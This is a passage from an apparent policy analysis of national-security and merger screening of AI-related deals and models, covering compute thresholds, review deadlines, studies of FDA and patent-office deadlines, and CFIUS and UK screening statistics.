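British law requires more certainty as a case advances. A minister may call in a deal if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security. To extend the review beyond the first 30 working days, the minister must reasonably believe that the risk exists or would arise. To make a final order, which can block or unwind the deal, the minister must be satisfied of the risk on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) and must reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate.

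The low standard for calling in a deal makes sense, because officials can hardly prove a risk before they have seen the documents. But it also makes a call-in weak evidence of the eventual decision, though a developer's other investors may well treat it as a bad sign.

### Whether to prefer numbers or judgement

Companies can apply fixed numerical thresholds without asking anyone. A founder can compare a share price with the merger threshold, or estimate the size of a training run, and plan accordingly. But companies can also use this knowledge to stay just below a threshold. A developer could stop training a little short of 10²⁵ operations, or an investor could buy notes that convert into shares later.

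Some laws limit attempts to stay below a review threshold. American merger law counts the shares a buyer already owns, which prevents the buyer from avoiding notification by simply splitting a purchase. If a deal was structured to avoid notification, the law applies to its substance. Converting notes into shares can also require a filing. The AI Act counts compute cumulatively for a similar reason. These rules work best against artificial arrangements, and they don't cover a company that needs less compute because its engineers found a more efficient method. Economists have separately studied what happens to mergers that fall below a size threshold.

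Companies can also structure deals around sector and nationality rules. Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* (2026) traces the EU reform partly to perceived loopholes in who counted as a "foreign" investor. In 2024 the US Treasury refused to publish a list of the Chinese companies covered by its outbound rules, because companies might restructure to escape the list and new start-ups would be missing from it. The Treasury also reasoned that investors in young companies have better information than the government. That is often true, but without a list, a small investor has to pay for its own inquiry. The October proposal offers some relief by allowing the Treasury to give non-binding feedback on a planned deal, though the Treasury may decline to do so.

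Thresholds also go out of date, although the AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's threshold as technology changes. The Commerce Department tried an automatic adjustment in its January 2025 export rule, which covered weights, the learned parameters that make up a trained model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the department considered training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule exempted any model that took less compute to train than the most advanced published model, so the threshold could rise as open models grew. To use the exemption, a developer would have needed a reliable estimate of the compute used to train someone else's model. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so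 nobody learned how well the adjustment would have worked.

A threat-based trigger can cover new risks without an amendment. If an investor turns out to have ties to a foreign intelligence service, officials can act regardless of the deal's price or the amount of compute involved. But companies that cannot foresee such a finding, including those whose deals are harmless, may pay for a voluntary filing as a precaution or refuse a foreign investor who would have been acceptable.

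Defenders reply that officials can publish the factors they consider even if they cannot predict each result. The British government's published statement covers the target, the acquirer and the degree of control. In the 2025 consultation, 78 per cent of those who responded through the online portal said they understood what made a call-in or final order more likely, up from 63 per cent in 2023. This evidence is modest because only 36 people or organisations used the portal, 39 per cent of them were law firms, and a company that understands the factors may still guess wrong about its own case.

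Officials could also settle part of the question in advance. In February 2026, the US Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) sought comments on a scheme that would let officials collect information about frequent foreign investors before a particular deal. This could make the threat part of the test quicker and more predictable. It would help a large fund that invests every month more than a first-time investor, and neither would learn from it how vulnerable the next target is.

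Secret criteria make it harder for developers to predict whether a review will be triggered. Because the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is classified, developers can't tune a model to stay just under it. Publishing the threshold might also show adversaries which cyber capabilities worry the government. But a classified threshold can go out of date just as a public one can.

### Two-step designs

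Lawmakers can combine the approaches by using a numerical threshold or sector list to decide who must notify, and a threat finding to decide which of those cases deserve an in-depth review. British investment law works this way in the sensitive sectors. A buyer can tell whether it must notify by checking its percentage stake and the target's activities, and the minister then decides whether to call the deal in.

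The revised EU regulation applies a similar idea to cooperation between governments. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) describes filtering criteria that limit notifications under the EU-wide cooperation mechanism to high-risk cases. National authorities would handle the rest on their own. The AI Act also has a second step, in which the developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below it.

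A dangerous deal may fall below the first screen. Governments usually address this with a call-in power, and Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026) reports that every EU country must adopt one. Depending on the country, officials will be able to call in a deal until at least 15 months, and at most five years, after it is completed. The uncertainty this creates for small deals is probably acceptable if officials rarely use the power and explain their reasons when they do. However, a developer that raises money every year could have several investments open to review at once.

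A screen can also be so broad that officials spend the first stage on harmless filings, which leaves less time for risky ones and makes a lapse more likely. Supporters of the current outbound thresholds could fairly cite the small number of notifications as a sign that those thresholds are not too broad. But the outbound programme lacks the second step. The Treasury could keep 10²³ as a reporting threshold and review individual deals above it, rather than banning them all. This would answer its complaint that compute cannot identify the most advanced models.

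For AI, compute seems better suited to the first step of a review than to the final decision. It is easy to estimate, and officials can set the threshold low enough to cover models trained more efficiently. But compute doesn't indicate who is buying the company, so an investment review would also need a sector or ownership test.

### A 12 per cent stake under each trigger

Suppose Sandpiper, an investment fund in Singapore, agrees to pay $132 million for 12 per cent of the shares and votes in Orrery, an American model developer, in a deal that includes an observer's seat on Orrery's board. A state pension fund supplies 30 per cent of Sandpiper's money. Orrery trained its latest model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and its medical chatbot stores identifiable health information about two million Americans.

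The deal's value is $1.9 million below the 2026 merger threshold, so the parties do not have to notify the FTC. If they had valued Orrery at $1.2 billion instead of $1.1 billion, the stake would have cost $144 million and they might have had to notify it, depending on the size of the two companies. The exemption for passive investors would not have applied, because it covers only stakes of up to 10 per cent.

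If Orrery is British, its work may well fall within the AI definition in the UK's sector list, but Sandpiper does not need approval in advance because its stake is below 25 per cent. The minister can still call the deal in if Sandpiper gains material influence over Orrery's policy, which the board seat might help to establish. That power normally lasts for six months after the minister learns of the deal, and for no more than five years after completion. From 2028, the deal could face mandatory screening if Orrery were Irish, its AI systems met the EU criteria, and the stake gave Sandpiper enough influence to count as a direct investment.

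The AI Act's compute threshold applies regardless of who invests in Orrery. The company's current model is below 10²⁵ operations, so it does not have to notify the Commission. If Orrery uses Sandpiper's money to plan a model of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for the European market, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

The American outbound rules would apply only if the fund were American and the developer Chinese. If the developer's model was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and had no military or surveillance purpose, the fund could buy the stake and report it afterwards. If the model was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the purchase would be illegal. The October proposal would make the purchase illegal in both cases.

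With the original nationalities restored, CFIUS has jurisdiction over the 12 per cent stake because Orrery holds health information about more than a million people and Sandpiper gets a board seat. The parties don't have to file on these facts, but they submit a full notice because they want the safe harbour. Officials examine the pension fund's influence over Sandpiper (the threat), the health records (the vulnerability) and the possibility that a foreign government could use the records to blackmail American officials (the consequence). On day 40 the Defense Department concludes that the risk is real and unresolved, and the committee opens an investigation.

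CFIUS would have had no jurisdiction over the deal if Sandpiper had given up the observer's seat, access to technical information and any part in Orrery's decisions. This would have been true even with the same pension fund behind the deal and the same two million health records in Orrery's files.

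## How deadlines and thresholds change decisions

Sandpiper, the fund in the last example, could have avoided a CFIUS review by giving up some of its rights in Orrery. Companies change their deals in this way to avoid triggering a review, and both companies and officials change their behavior in response to deadlines. Economists and legal scholars have measured some of these changes in drug approval, patent examination and ordinary mergers, where governments have decided enough cases to make measurement possible.

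### Who gains from delay

In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it affects which private groups, citizens and officials benefit and which lose. Delay in a merger review hurts a buyer whose financing is about to expire and helps a competitor who wants the deal to collapse.

The default outcome determines who must act to avoid losing. In an article on temporary legislation, Gersen observes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default rules. Supporters of a temporary law must win another vote to keep it, while opponents of a permanent law must win one to repeal it. Likewise, if a merger may proceed when the review period ends, officials who object must finish in time, and the companies may gain by answering slowly. If the merger is barred until officials approve it, the companies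 will hurry to supply documents, but an official can stop the deal by doing nothing. Other rules can offset these incentives. After an American second request, for example, slow answers only prolong the companies' own wait.

Deadlines also differ in whether officials can still act after missing them. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, draws on *Dolan v. United States*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision that recognised deadlines meant to make officials act quickly without removing their power to act late. Wu points out that a deadline that removes the power is a poor way to make a reluctant agency act, since missing it excuses the agency from a job it never wanted. EU merger law has something of this problem. If the Commission dreaded prohibiting a popular merger, it could in principle let the deadline pass, and the merger would be approved without anyone having to sign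 the decision.

In *Statutory Hammers*, Lipton (2026) argues for harsh defaults by comparing two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American financial reform. A statutory hammer is a strict rule that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. Congress wrote strict mortgage-lending standards into the act that would apply unless a new consumer agency issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders sent the agency a lot of data, the agency adjusted its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. For debit card fees, Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep them "reasonable and proportional" to costs but set no figure to apply in the meantime. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, adopted one of 21 cents plus a small percentage, and was still defending it in court in 2026.

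Lipton's explanation is that the lenders would have got something worse if the rulemaking had failed, whereas the banks would have got unregulated fees. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit the debit card case well. Merchants brought the lawsuits because they wanted a lower cap, even though winning could leave them with no cap at all. Mortgage lenders were also politically weak just after a housing crash, and comparing two cases cannot separate the effect of that weakness from the effect of the default outcome.

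For a review of individual deals, a short calculation helps to show which default is less harmful. Let *p* be the share of lapsed cases that would cause harm, *H* the average damage from letting one of those through, and *B* the average loss from blocking a harmless one. Letting every lapsed case proceed costs *pH* per case on average, and barring every one costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Letting them proceed is cheaper as long as

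*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If a harmful deal does nine times as much damage as a wrongly blocked one, and 10 per cent of the deals left undecided at the deadline are harmful, then approving them all does as much damage as blocking them all. The harmful share is probably much lower than 10 per cent among all mergers above a size threshold, but it may well be higher among those in an in-depth review, because an official has already seen signs of trouble in each. A legislature could therefore reasonably let a deal proceed if the initial review deadline passes without a decision, but keep it barred if the in-depth review deadline does.

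The formula leaves out how each default changes behaviour. If officials know that a deal will be blocked when they miss the deadline, they may finish fewer reviews, which means more harmless deals are blocked. Companies may propose more doubtful deals if they expect a missed deadline to clear them.

### Whether deadlines make agencies faster

The broadest data come from American rulemaking, in which agencies write general regulations. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compiled records of how often Congress and the courts set deadlines for regulations and how agencies responded. Deadlines generally sped agencies up only modestly. Agencies that missed deadlines often missed them by a lot. Wu cites the same research for a mean overrun of 386 days, and 508 days for significant regulations.

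Gersen and O'Connell also found that deadlines tend to apply to more important regulations. Those would probably take longer anyway, so comparing regulations with and without deadlines may understate how much a deadline speeds them up.

Federal agencies often miss statutory deadlines. The Environmental Protection Agency was late with 256 of 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required, according to a government audit that Wu cites. Mastrodimos (2023) reports more than 1,400 missed statutory deadlines across federal agencies, and Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, note that agencies sometimes never issue the regulation. Congress is partly to blame. The Dodd-Frank Act called for more than 400 rules within a year, and agencies had written only 224 of them by May 2023.

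The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes options for Congress that range from non-binding time frames to statutory penalties for late agencies. Wu thinks penalties work best against an agency that is shirking and has staff to spare. An agency without spare staff will meet the deadline by neglecting other work. As an alternative, Wu proposes that courts review a regulation less strictly if the agency issued it on time, but the agency might then write worse regulations. This reward would also give CFIUS little incentive, because courts already cannot review the President's findings.

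The finding about resources matters most for AI reviews. Gersen and O'Connell describe deadlines as moving staff and money from work without a deadline to work with one. If the same unit handles merger reviews and investigations of completed deals, a statutory deadline for the reviews could easily slow down the investigations, which have none. Agencies under a deadline also used interim final rules more often, and these take effect before officials have considered public comments. A merger authority under a deadline might similarly talk to fewer of the companies' customers and competitors, who often know the most about a deal's likely effects.

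Rulemaking is still an imperfect guide to transaction reviews. An environmental agency that issues a rule a year late usually loses only time, whereas a merger authority that misses its deadline may lose its power to stop the deal. The merger authority therefore has a stronger reason to decide on time, and may be more tempted to decide on too little evidence.

### When more cases arrive than officials can examine

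A deadline sets the date by which officials must finish a review but does not give them more working hours. Suppose a hypothetical unit can complete four in-depth reviews a month. New cases arrive on the first day of each 30-day month, officials work on the oldest first, and a case lapses if they have not finished it by its deadline.

If three cases arrive each month, the unit examines all of them. If eight arrive, it can examine four within the 30-day limit, and the other four lapse. The table shows the results over a year, starting with no backlog.

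| Design | Cases received | Examined | Lapsed | Open at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cases a month, 30-day clock | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight cases a month, 30-day clock | 96 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Eight cases a month, 90-day clock | 96 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Narrower trigger: four cases a month, 30-day clock | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the staff: eight cases a month, 30-day clock | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |

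Under the 90-day clock, nothing lapses for the first four months, so the change looks like a success, but the backlog grows by four cases a month. At the end of the fifth month, four of the cases that arrived in the third month lapse, and four more lapse every month after that, as under the shorter clock. By the end of the year, the unit has examined the same 48 cases, and half of the 16 still open will lapse too. Companies that used to get an answer within a month now wait nearly three months.

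A longer time limit helps when cases arrive unevenly. If a unit can review four cases a month and receives six one month and two the next, it has to let two of the six lapse under a 30-day limit but can finish all eight under a 90-day limit. A longer limit also helps when a necessary test takes 60 days, because adding staff can't shorten the test to 30. Neither benefit lasts if the unit keeps receiving more cases than it can handle.

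Narrowing the trigger can exclude dangerous cases, which the table does not show. The unit still examines only 48 cases a year, so a narrower trigger helps only if those 48 include more of the dangerous ones. Suppose 12 of the original 96 cases are dangerous. If officials take cases in order of arrival, they will examine about six of the 12. A narrower trigger that keeps ten of the 12 is a large improvement. But if a crude cut-off halves the caseload and also excludes half the dangerous cases, officials still examine only six, and the other six go through without being counted as lapses.

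Officials might prefer to give each of the eight cases half the usual hours. Whether this is better depends on when in a review they tend to find problems. Suppose each case hides one serious problem, and a full review finds it 80 per cent of the time. If each half of a review is equally likely to catch a problem that is still hidden, half a review finds it about 55 per cent of the time. Eight half-reviews would then find 4.4 problems a month on average, compared with 3.2 from four full reviews. But if officials need the first half just to gather documents or set up a test, eight half-reviews find nothing. In both situations, all eight cases would end in a reasoned decision and none would lapse, so a count of lapses would not show whether the half-reviews were finding problems.

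### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to time targets since 1992, when it agreed to them with the pharmaceutical industry in exchange for the power to collect fees. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90 per cent of new drug applications within ten months, with a six-month target for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. No law requires the agency to meet these targets, and a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. KFF Health News reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, which must have benefited many patients.

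In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn investigated whether the faster reviews were also less careful. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, counting how many in each group the agency later withdrew for safety reasons or gave a "black box" warning, its most serious kind. The first published figures were 14 per cent for the drugs approved near a deadline and 3 per cent for the rest.

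The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter conceded that he and his co-authors had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the agency's own records had also "missed a whole bunch". He put his raw data online. The corrected figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005 were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others.

That is about 13 drugs in the smaller group and 11 in the larger. A gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, so the link still held after the correction. But the counts are so small that a few warnings were enough to cut the ratio from nearly five to three.

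The study uses approval dates to separate hurried decisions from unhurried ones, but those dates are not random. A drug with an ambiguous safety record raises more questions, so its review is more likely to last until the final weeks before the deadline. Such a drug might have caused problems later even if officials had spent another year reviewing it. Drugs approved just after a deadline are a better comparison than drugs approved early, because their reviews were also long but officials no longer had a target to meet.

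Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with richer data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They found that decisions pile up before deadlines, and again linked approvals made just before deadlines to later safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested to them that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study for the agency, so he knew its records well and had a reason to defend the FDA. Carpenter warned that no single drug's history proves the effect, and he preferred hiring more reviewers to setting deadlines.

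Officials also hurry to meet dates that no rule imposes. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 per cent of approvals came in December, compared with about 8.5 per cent if they were spread evenly. The pattern appears in countries with different laws and holidays, so a quirk of the American system is unlikely to explain it. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs whose approval was most rushed. Companies might still choose to submit different kinds of drugs at different times of year, so this comparison has some of the same weakness as the earlier studies.

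Formal deadlines may have reduced the FDA's year-end rush, which complicates the case against them. Each application has its own deadline, and the dates fall throughout the year. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* quotes the agency's response that almost 40 per cent of its approvals came in December before the 1992 law, and that approvals have been more evenly spread since. For drugs with a wholly new active ingredient, the December share fell to about 12 per cent. The researchers also found that the formal targets did not drive the increase in adverse effects. At CFIUS, by contrast, the waiting notices all restarted together after the 2026 funding lapse.

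The FDA case is most useful for AI reviews because missing a target date did not allow a drug to be sold, yet approvals still clustered just before the date. A law that keeps a deal barred after the deadline passes would prevent deals from going ahead unexamined, but officials could still approve a barely examined one to meet a target. The 30 days of early access in Executive Order 14409 could have a similar effect, even without a legal consequence, if a developer has announced a launch date and senior officials do not want to be blamed for the delay.

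The size of the effect is much harder to apply from drug reviews to AI reviews. Doctors report side effects, and a pill's chemical composition is the same years after approval. But a developer may update a model several times in the months after a review, or connect it to new tools, so a later problem doesn't necessarily mean that officials missed something. There are also too few AI reviews to study. Under the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 140 hurried and 140 unhurried reviews to detect a gap as wide as the one in the corrected FDA figures. At an assumed 20 frontier releases a year, collecting them would take 14 years.

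### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent and Trademark Office offers a cleaner test because it sets how many hours an examiner may spend on an application and reduces them with each promotion. It assumes that experienced examiners work faster. An examiner near the top of the pay scale gets roughly half as long as one near the bottom for an application in the same technology.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wegman used about 1.4 million applications filed from 2001 onwards to follow individual examiners through promotions, which reduce the time they get for each application. The average review took 19 hours. After a promotion, the same examiner searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that take longest to prepare, and granted more patents. They estimated that the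 office's grant rate would fall by more than ten percentage points if every examiner had as many hours as a junior one. The extra patents also seemed weaker than average, judging partly by how the same inventions fared at the European and Japanese offices.

Each examiner is compared with their own earlier record, so the higher grant rate can't be explained by senior examiners being more lenient people. Experience is a more serious rival explanation, because an examiner who has seen thousands of applications may recognise a good one quickly. But experience builds up gradually, while the grant rate jumped at promotion, when the hours fell. Some promotions also bring more authority to sign decisions without a supervisor, which could itself raise the grant rate. But the rate also jumped at promotions that left signing authority unchanged, so the added authority is unlikely to explain the whole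 increase.

Whether reviewers who are short of time approve more or refuse more probably depends on the default. In the United States, an applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs short of time grants more. US and EU merger law similarly requires officials to build a case against a deal, so a shortage of time should lead to more clearances. Under a law that required applicants to prove their products safe, overworked reviewers might refuse more or ask for more information, which would harm good applications.

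Frakes and Wegman later studied procrastination in the same office and found that examiners submitted nearly half of their first substantive reports right before the relevant deadline. The main harm was delay, because hurried reports needed correction in later rounds. A merger authority often has no later round in which to correct a hurried clearance.

Patent examination is also far more routine than an AI review. A patent examiner works alone, under a quota, on a familiar kind of document, and few decisions attract attention. A team assessing a frontier model or a large chip sale has senior officials watching and can ask other departments for help. It can probably find extra hours for one important case, though not for eight at once. But patent examiners know from long practice what a thorough search looks like. Officials who test AI models are still working that out, so they may not realise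 how much a shorter review has missed.

### Mergers that no longer had to be notified

In February 2001 the United States raised the size above which companies had to report a merger to the government from $15 million to $50 million. Reported mergers fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal year 2002. The new threshold caused only part of this fall, because a recession and the collapse of internet shares also reduced the number of mergers.

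Wollmann, in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), dealt with this problem by comparing the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to notify, since the recession affected both. Government investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, but there was no similar drop for the larger ones. Wollmann also found that mergers between direct competitors increased among the newly exempt deals. Mergers between companies in unrelated lines of business, which the antitrust agencies were unlikely to challenge, did not increase in the same way.

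This last comparison is evidence against the most innocent explanation, that companies merged more because they no longer had to pay a filing fee and lawyers, since companies in unrelated businesses saved the same money. Something else may still have encouraged small competitors to merge just then, perhaps the end of the internet boom, which left many weak companies looking for a buyer. Official industry codes are also a rough guide to who competes with whom. Some of the additional mergers may have been good for customers, since a merger between competitors can cut costs. Wollmann's later work on dialysis clinics is more direct evidence of harm. The FTC regularly required companies to sell clinics in the deals they reported but almost never in exempt ones, and patients' health outcomes worsened after exempt takeovers.

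The agencies could still have investigated any of the exempt mergers but mostly did not, presumably because they had not heard of them or no longer thought a lawsuit was worthwhile. A call-in power may therefore achieve little if officials have no regular way to learn about small deals.

Companies also arrange deals to fall below a threshold. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found about 40 per cent more American acquisitions than expected just below the value that triggers notification. The contracts for these deals often gave the parties more freedom to agree a lower official value. The acquirers' competitors also became more profitable afterwards, a sign that competition had weakened across the market. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the pharmaceutical acquisitions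 it studied were attempts to shut down a competing drug project. Such deals were disproportionately common just below the threshold.

Both studies identify manipulation from a cluster of deals just below the threshold. Without a threshold, about as many deals should be worth slightly less than that figure as slightly more. Negotiators' preference for round prices can also produce a cluster, but it cannot easily explain one that moves with the American threshold, which has changed every year since 2005 to amounts such as $133.9 million. The method can show manipulation across many deals, but it cannot establish that any particular deal was manipulated. The invented Orrery deal fell $1.9 million short of the 2026 threshold, and nobody could tell from the price alone whether the parties had intended this.

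Researchers cannot easily repeat these studies for CFIUS, which keeps its case files confidential and has no minimum deal value. The merger evidence applies fairly directly to acquisitions of AI start-ups, which fall under the same notification rules. It is less helpful for model releases. A new product is public from its first day, so officials will hear about it whether or not the developer notified them, though perhaps too late to recall it. A developer could also submit a version with some of the model's cyber capability held back and restore it in an update, which a study of announced releases would count as an ordinary improvement.

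## How long reviews take in practice

CFIUS keeps its case files confidential but must report totals to Congress every year, and the British government and the American merger agencies publish similar counts. Few of these figures are specific to AI companies. They still give a fair idea of how long an AI company might wait, although each agency chooses which days to count.

### How many filings get an in-depth review

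In its report for 2025, CFIUS counts 207 full notices, 114 of which it investigated, and 140 of the shorter declarations. The FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ), which share American merger review, could have sent a second request in 1,944 deals in the year to September 2025 and did so in 41, according to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report*. British investment screening officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals in the year to March 2026 and called in 54, according to Macfarlanes' *More screenings, but fewer interventions*.

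| Review | Period | Filings | In-depth reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS, full notices | 2025 | 207 | 114 | 55% |
| CFIUS, notices and declarations | 2025 | 347 | 114 | 33% |
| UK investment screening | Year to March 2026 | 1,220 | 54 | 4.4% |
| US mergers | Year to September 2025 | 1,944 | 41 | 2.1% |

Chambers' guide estimates the European Commission's share at about 3 per cent, close to the British and American merger figures. CFIUS investigates a far larger share of its notices, mainly because different companies file. Merger thresholds bring in every large deal, including those between companies that don't compete. Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals, so a foreign buyer whose deal is obviously harmless can send a declaration instead of a notice, or file nothing. CFIUS also counts a refiled notice as a new one and may investigate it again.

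British figures allow a better comparison of voluntary and compulsory filing, because the same officials handle both. In the year to March 2025, according to the government's annual report on the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, officials accepted 942 mandatory notifications and called in 28 of those deals, about 3 per cent. They accepted 116 voluntary notifications and called in 20, about 17 per cent. Companies presumably volunteer when their lawyers see a risk, so the lawyers' judgement was a much better guide to worrying deals than the sector list. A purely voluntary system would still be a mistake, because it would have missed some of the 28 and a buyer with something to hide would not file. But officials evidently spend a lot of time on harmless deals because of the list.

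In American merger review, the number of second requests has changed much less than the number of filings. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2021, the number of deals eligible for a second request more than doubled, from 1,580 to 3,413, while second requests rose from 48 to 66. The next year, the agencies sent 47 second requests, though more than 3,000 deals were eligible. A fixed number of agency staff could explain this pattern, but so could a boom in mostly harmless deals. Annual totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

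### Observed times and legal limits

The British figures in the table come from Macfarlanes and from Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), and cover the year to March 2026. The CFIUS figures are for 2025 and leave out the days when a government shutdown suspended the deadlines.

| Stage | Legal limit | Observed time |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS, declaration | 30 days | Average 30.1, median 30 |
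| CFIUS, notice closed in the first stage | 45 days | Average 45.4, median 45 |
| CFIUS, notice closed in an investigation | 90 days for both stages | Average 82.8, median 91 |
| UK, acceptance of a mandatory notification | No fixed limit | Median 11 working days |
| UK, acceptance to call-in | 30 working days | 29 for mandatory filings, 30 for voluntary ones |
| UK, call-in to clearance | 30 working days, then 45 more | 24 working days on the clock, 47 calendar days in all |
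| UK, call-in to final order | 30 working days, then 45 more | 69 working days on the clock, 97 calendar days in all |

Most of these times are at or very near the limit. A CFIUS review can run past its forty-fifth day only when that day falls on a weekend or holiday, so an average of 45.4 means hardly any reviews closed early. A harmless deal spends about as long in review as one that divides the committee. Several departments have to agree on each clearance, and they may need the whole period or may just work to the deadline. Researchers can't easily tell which, because the method Carpenter and colleagues used on drug approvals needs a group of decisions made well before the deadline.

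CFIUS also reports that it cleared 67 per cent of transactions within the first 30 or 45 days, but it cleared at most 182 of 347 filings in that time (92 declarations and up to 90 notices), or 52 per cent. The official figure probably counts each deal once, even if the parties filed twice. Subtracting the 37 notices that parties refiled during the year and the 36 declarations that CFIUS asked them to replace with notices leaves 274 filings, and 182 is 66 per cent of that. The higher figure is more useful to a company planning a deal.

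The share of CFIUS notices that went to an investigation fell from 69 per cent in 2018, when Congress lengthened the first stage of review, to 49 per cent in 2019. But the share had been only 46 per cent in 2016, under the shorter limit, and it has stayed between 55 and 57 per cent since 2022. The mix of investors and deals changed too much over those years for the drop in 2019 to be strong evidence that officials had been opening investigations merely to get more time.

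British officials clear most of the deals they call in, usually within the first 30 working days. Extended reviews are more likely to end in a final order. In the year to March 2025, 17 of the 22 extended cases that reached a decision ended in one, as did seven of 12 the following year. A developer whose review is extended should probably start working out which conditions it could accept.

### The wait outside the official count

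British officials decided every accepted case within the 30-day limit in the year to March 2026, but they took longer than before to accept notifications. The median wait for a mandatory notification to be accepted rose from four working days in 2022–23 to 11 in 2025–26. Macfarlanes attributes the delay to the number of notifications reviewed, which rose from 766 to 1,220 over the same period. Officials have a strict deadline for decisions but none for acceptance, so an overstretched office would probably fall behind on acceptance. If officials call the deal in, the company has typically waited about 40 working days, or eight weeks, before the in-depth review begins.

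A company loses more time if officials reject its notification. In 2024–25 officials took a median of 20 working days to reject a mandatory notification and give reasons, up from 13 the year before. The most common reason for rejection, in 12 of 37 cases, was that the company should have filed a mandatory notification.

Current figures can be hard to get. In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked for the longest and average acceptance times in the previous three months and the previous year. Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Investment in UK* (2026) records that the minister referred to the annual report for 2024–25, which covered neither period.

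CFIUS's official average review time can fall even while companies wait longer. Investigated cases took 82.8 days on average in 2025, down from 87.5 in 2024, according to Reed Smith. But parties withdrew and refiled 51 notices from 2025, compared with 42 from 2024, as Mondaq's *Treasury Releases 2024 CFIUS Annual Report* shows. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the refiled share as 18 per cent in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 25 per cent in 2025. The hypothetical Halvorsen deal, which could take 217 days from the first draft, would appear in the statistics as two notices of about 90 days each.

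CFIUS says parties mostly withdrew after learning that the committee saw a security risk, because they wanted more time to consider its conditions. By this account, refiling mainly gives parties time to negotiate. The committee used its one lawful extension for only eight notices, so withdrawing and refiling has in effect become the usual way to extend a difficult case.

### Approvals that leave no trace

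The American merger agencies publish how many investigations they open but not how long they take. In 90.3 per cent of the deals reported in the year to September 2025, neither agency opened even a preliminary investigation, according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. The public record does not show how many of these filings officials read carefully.

Early termination, in which an agency ends the waiting period ahead of time, is one of the few signs that an agency looked at a deal. The agencies granted it in 265 deals that year. Even if neither agency investigated any of those deals, about 1,490 others, or roughly three-quarters of the total, went ahead without an investigation or early termination. Early termination was almost useless as a sign in the previous three fiscal years, 2022 to 2024, because the agencies granted it in only eight of the 2,983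 deals for which companies requested it. In fiscal year 2020 they had granted 76 per cent of such requests.

How much officials can learn in 30 days depends partly on what the companies have to submit. A longer American merger form took effect on 10 February 2025, and the agencies said it helped them screen deals within the first waiting period. Companies reported 213 deals that February, compared with 139 a year earlier, and then 75 in March, apparently because many had hurried to use the old form. A federal court struck down the new form in February 2026, and the agencies have gone back to accepting the old one, which they consider inadequate for modern mergers.

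In-depth American merger reviews often end without a public explanation. Akin's *Agency Time Report* (2026) counts 16 enforcement actions in 2025 and only two closing statements, in which an agency explains why it dropped a case. The agencies had sent 59 second requests in fiscal year 2024. Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement* also found that the most common outcome in the third quarter of 2025 was no statement. Law firms now compile their own datasets from public sources, and they sell advice to companies worried about these delays.

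British and CFIUS statistics distinguish decisions from lapses. British officials must either clear or call in every notification they accept, and they report doing so on time. CFIUS lists the declarations on which it reached no conclusion, of which there were 11 in 2025, or 8 per cent. Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* notes that this left the parties without a safe harbour. In the EU, outsiders could identify a merger approved by default because the Commission publishes its final decisions. But none of these authorities publishes the hours its officials spent on a case, so outsiders can tell that someone made a decision but not how thorough the review was.

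### Deals that drop out or never start

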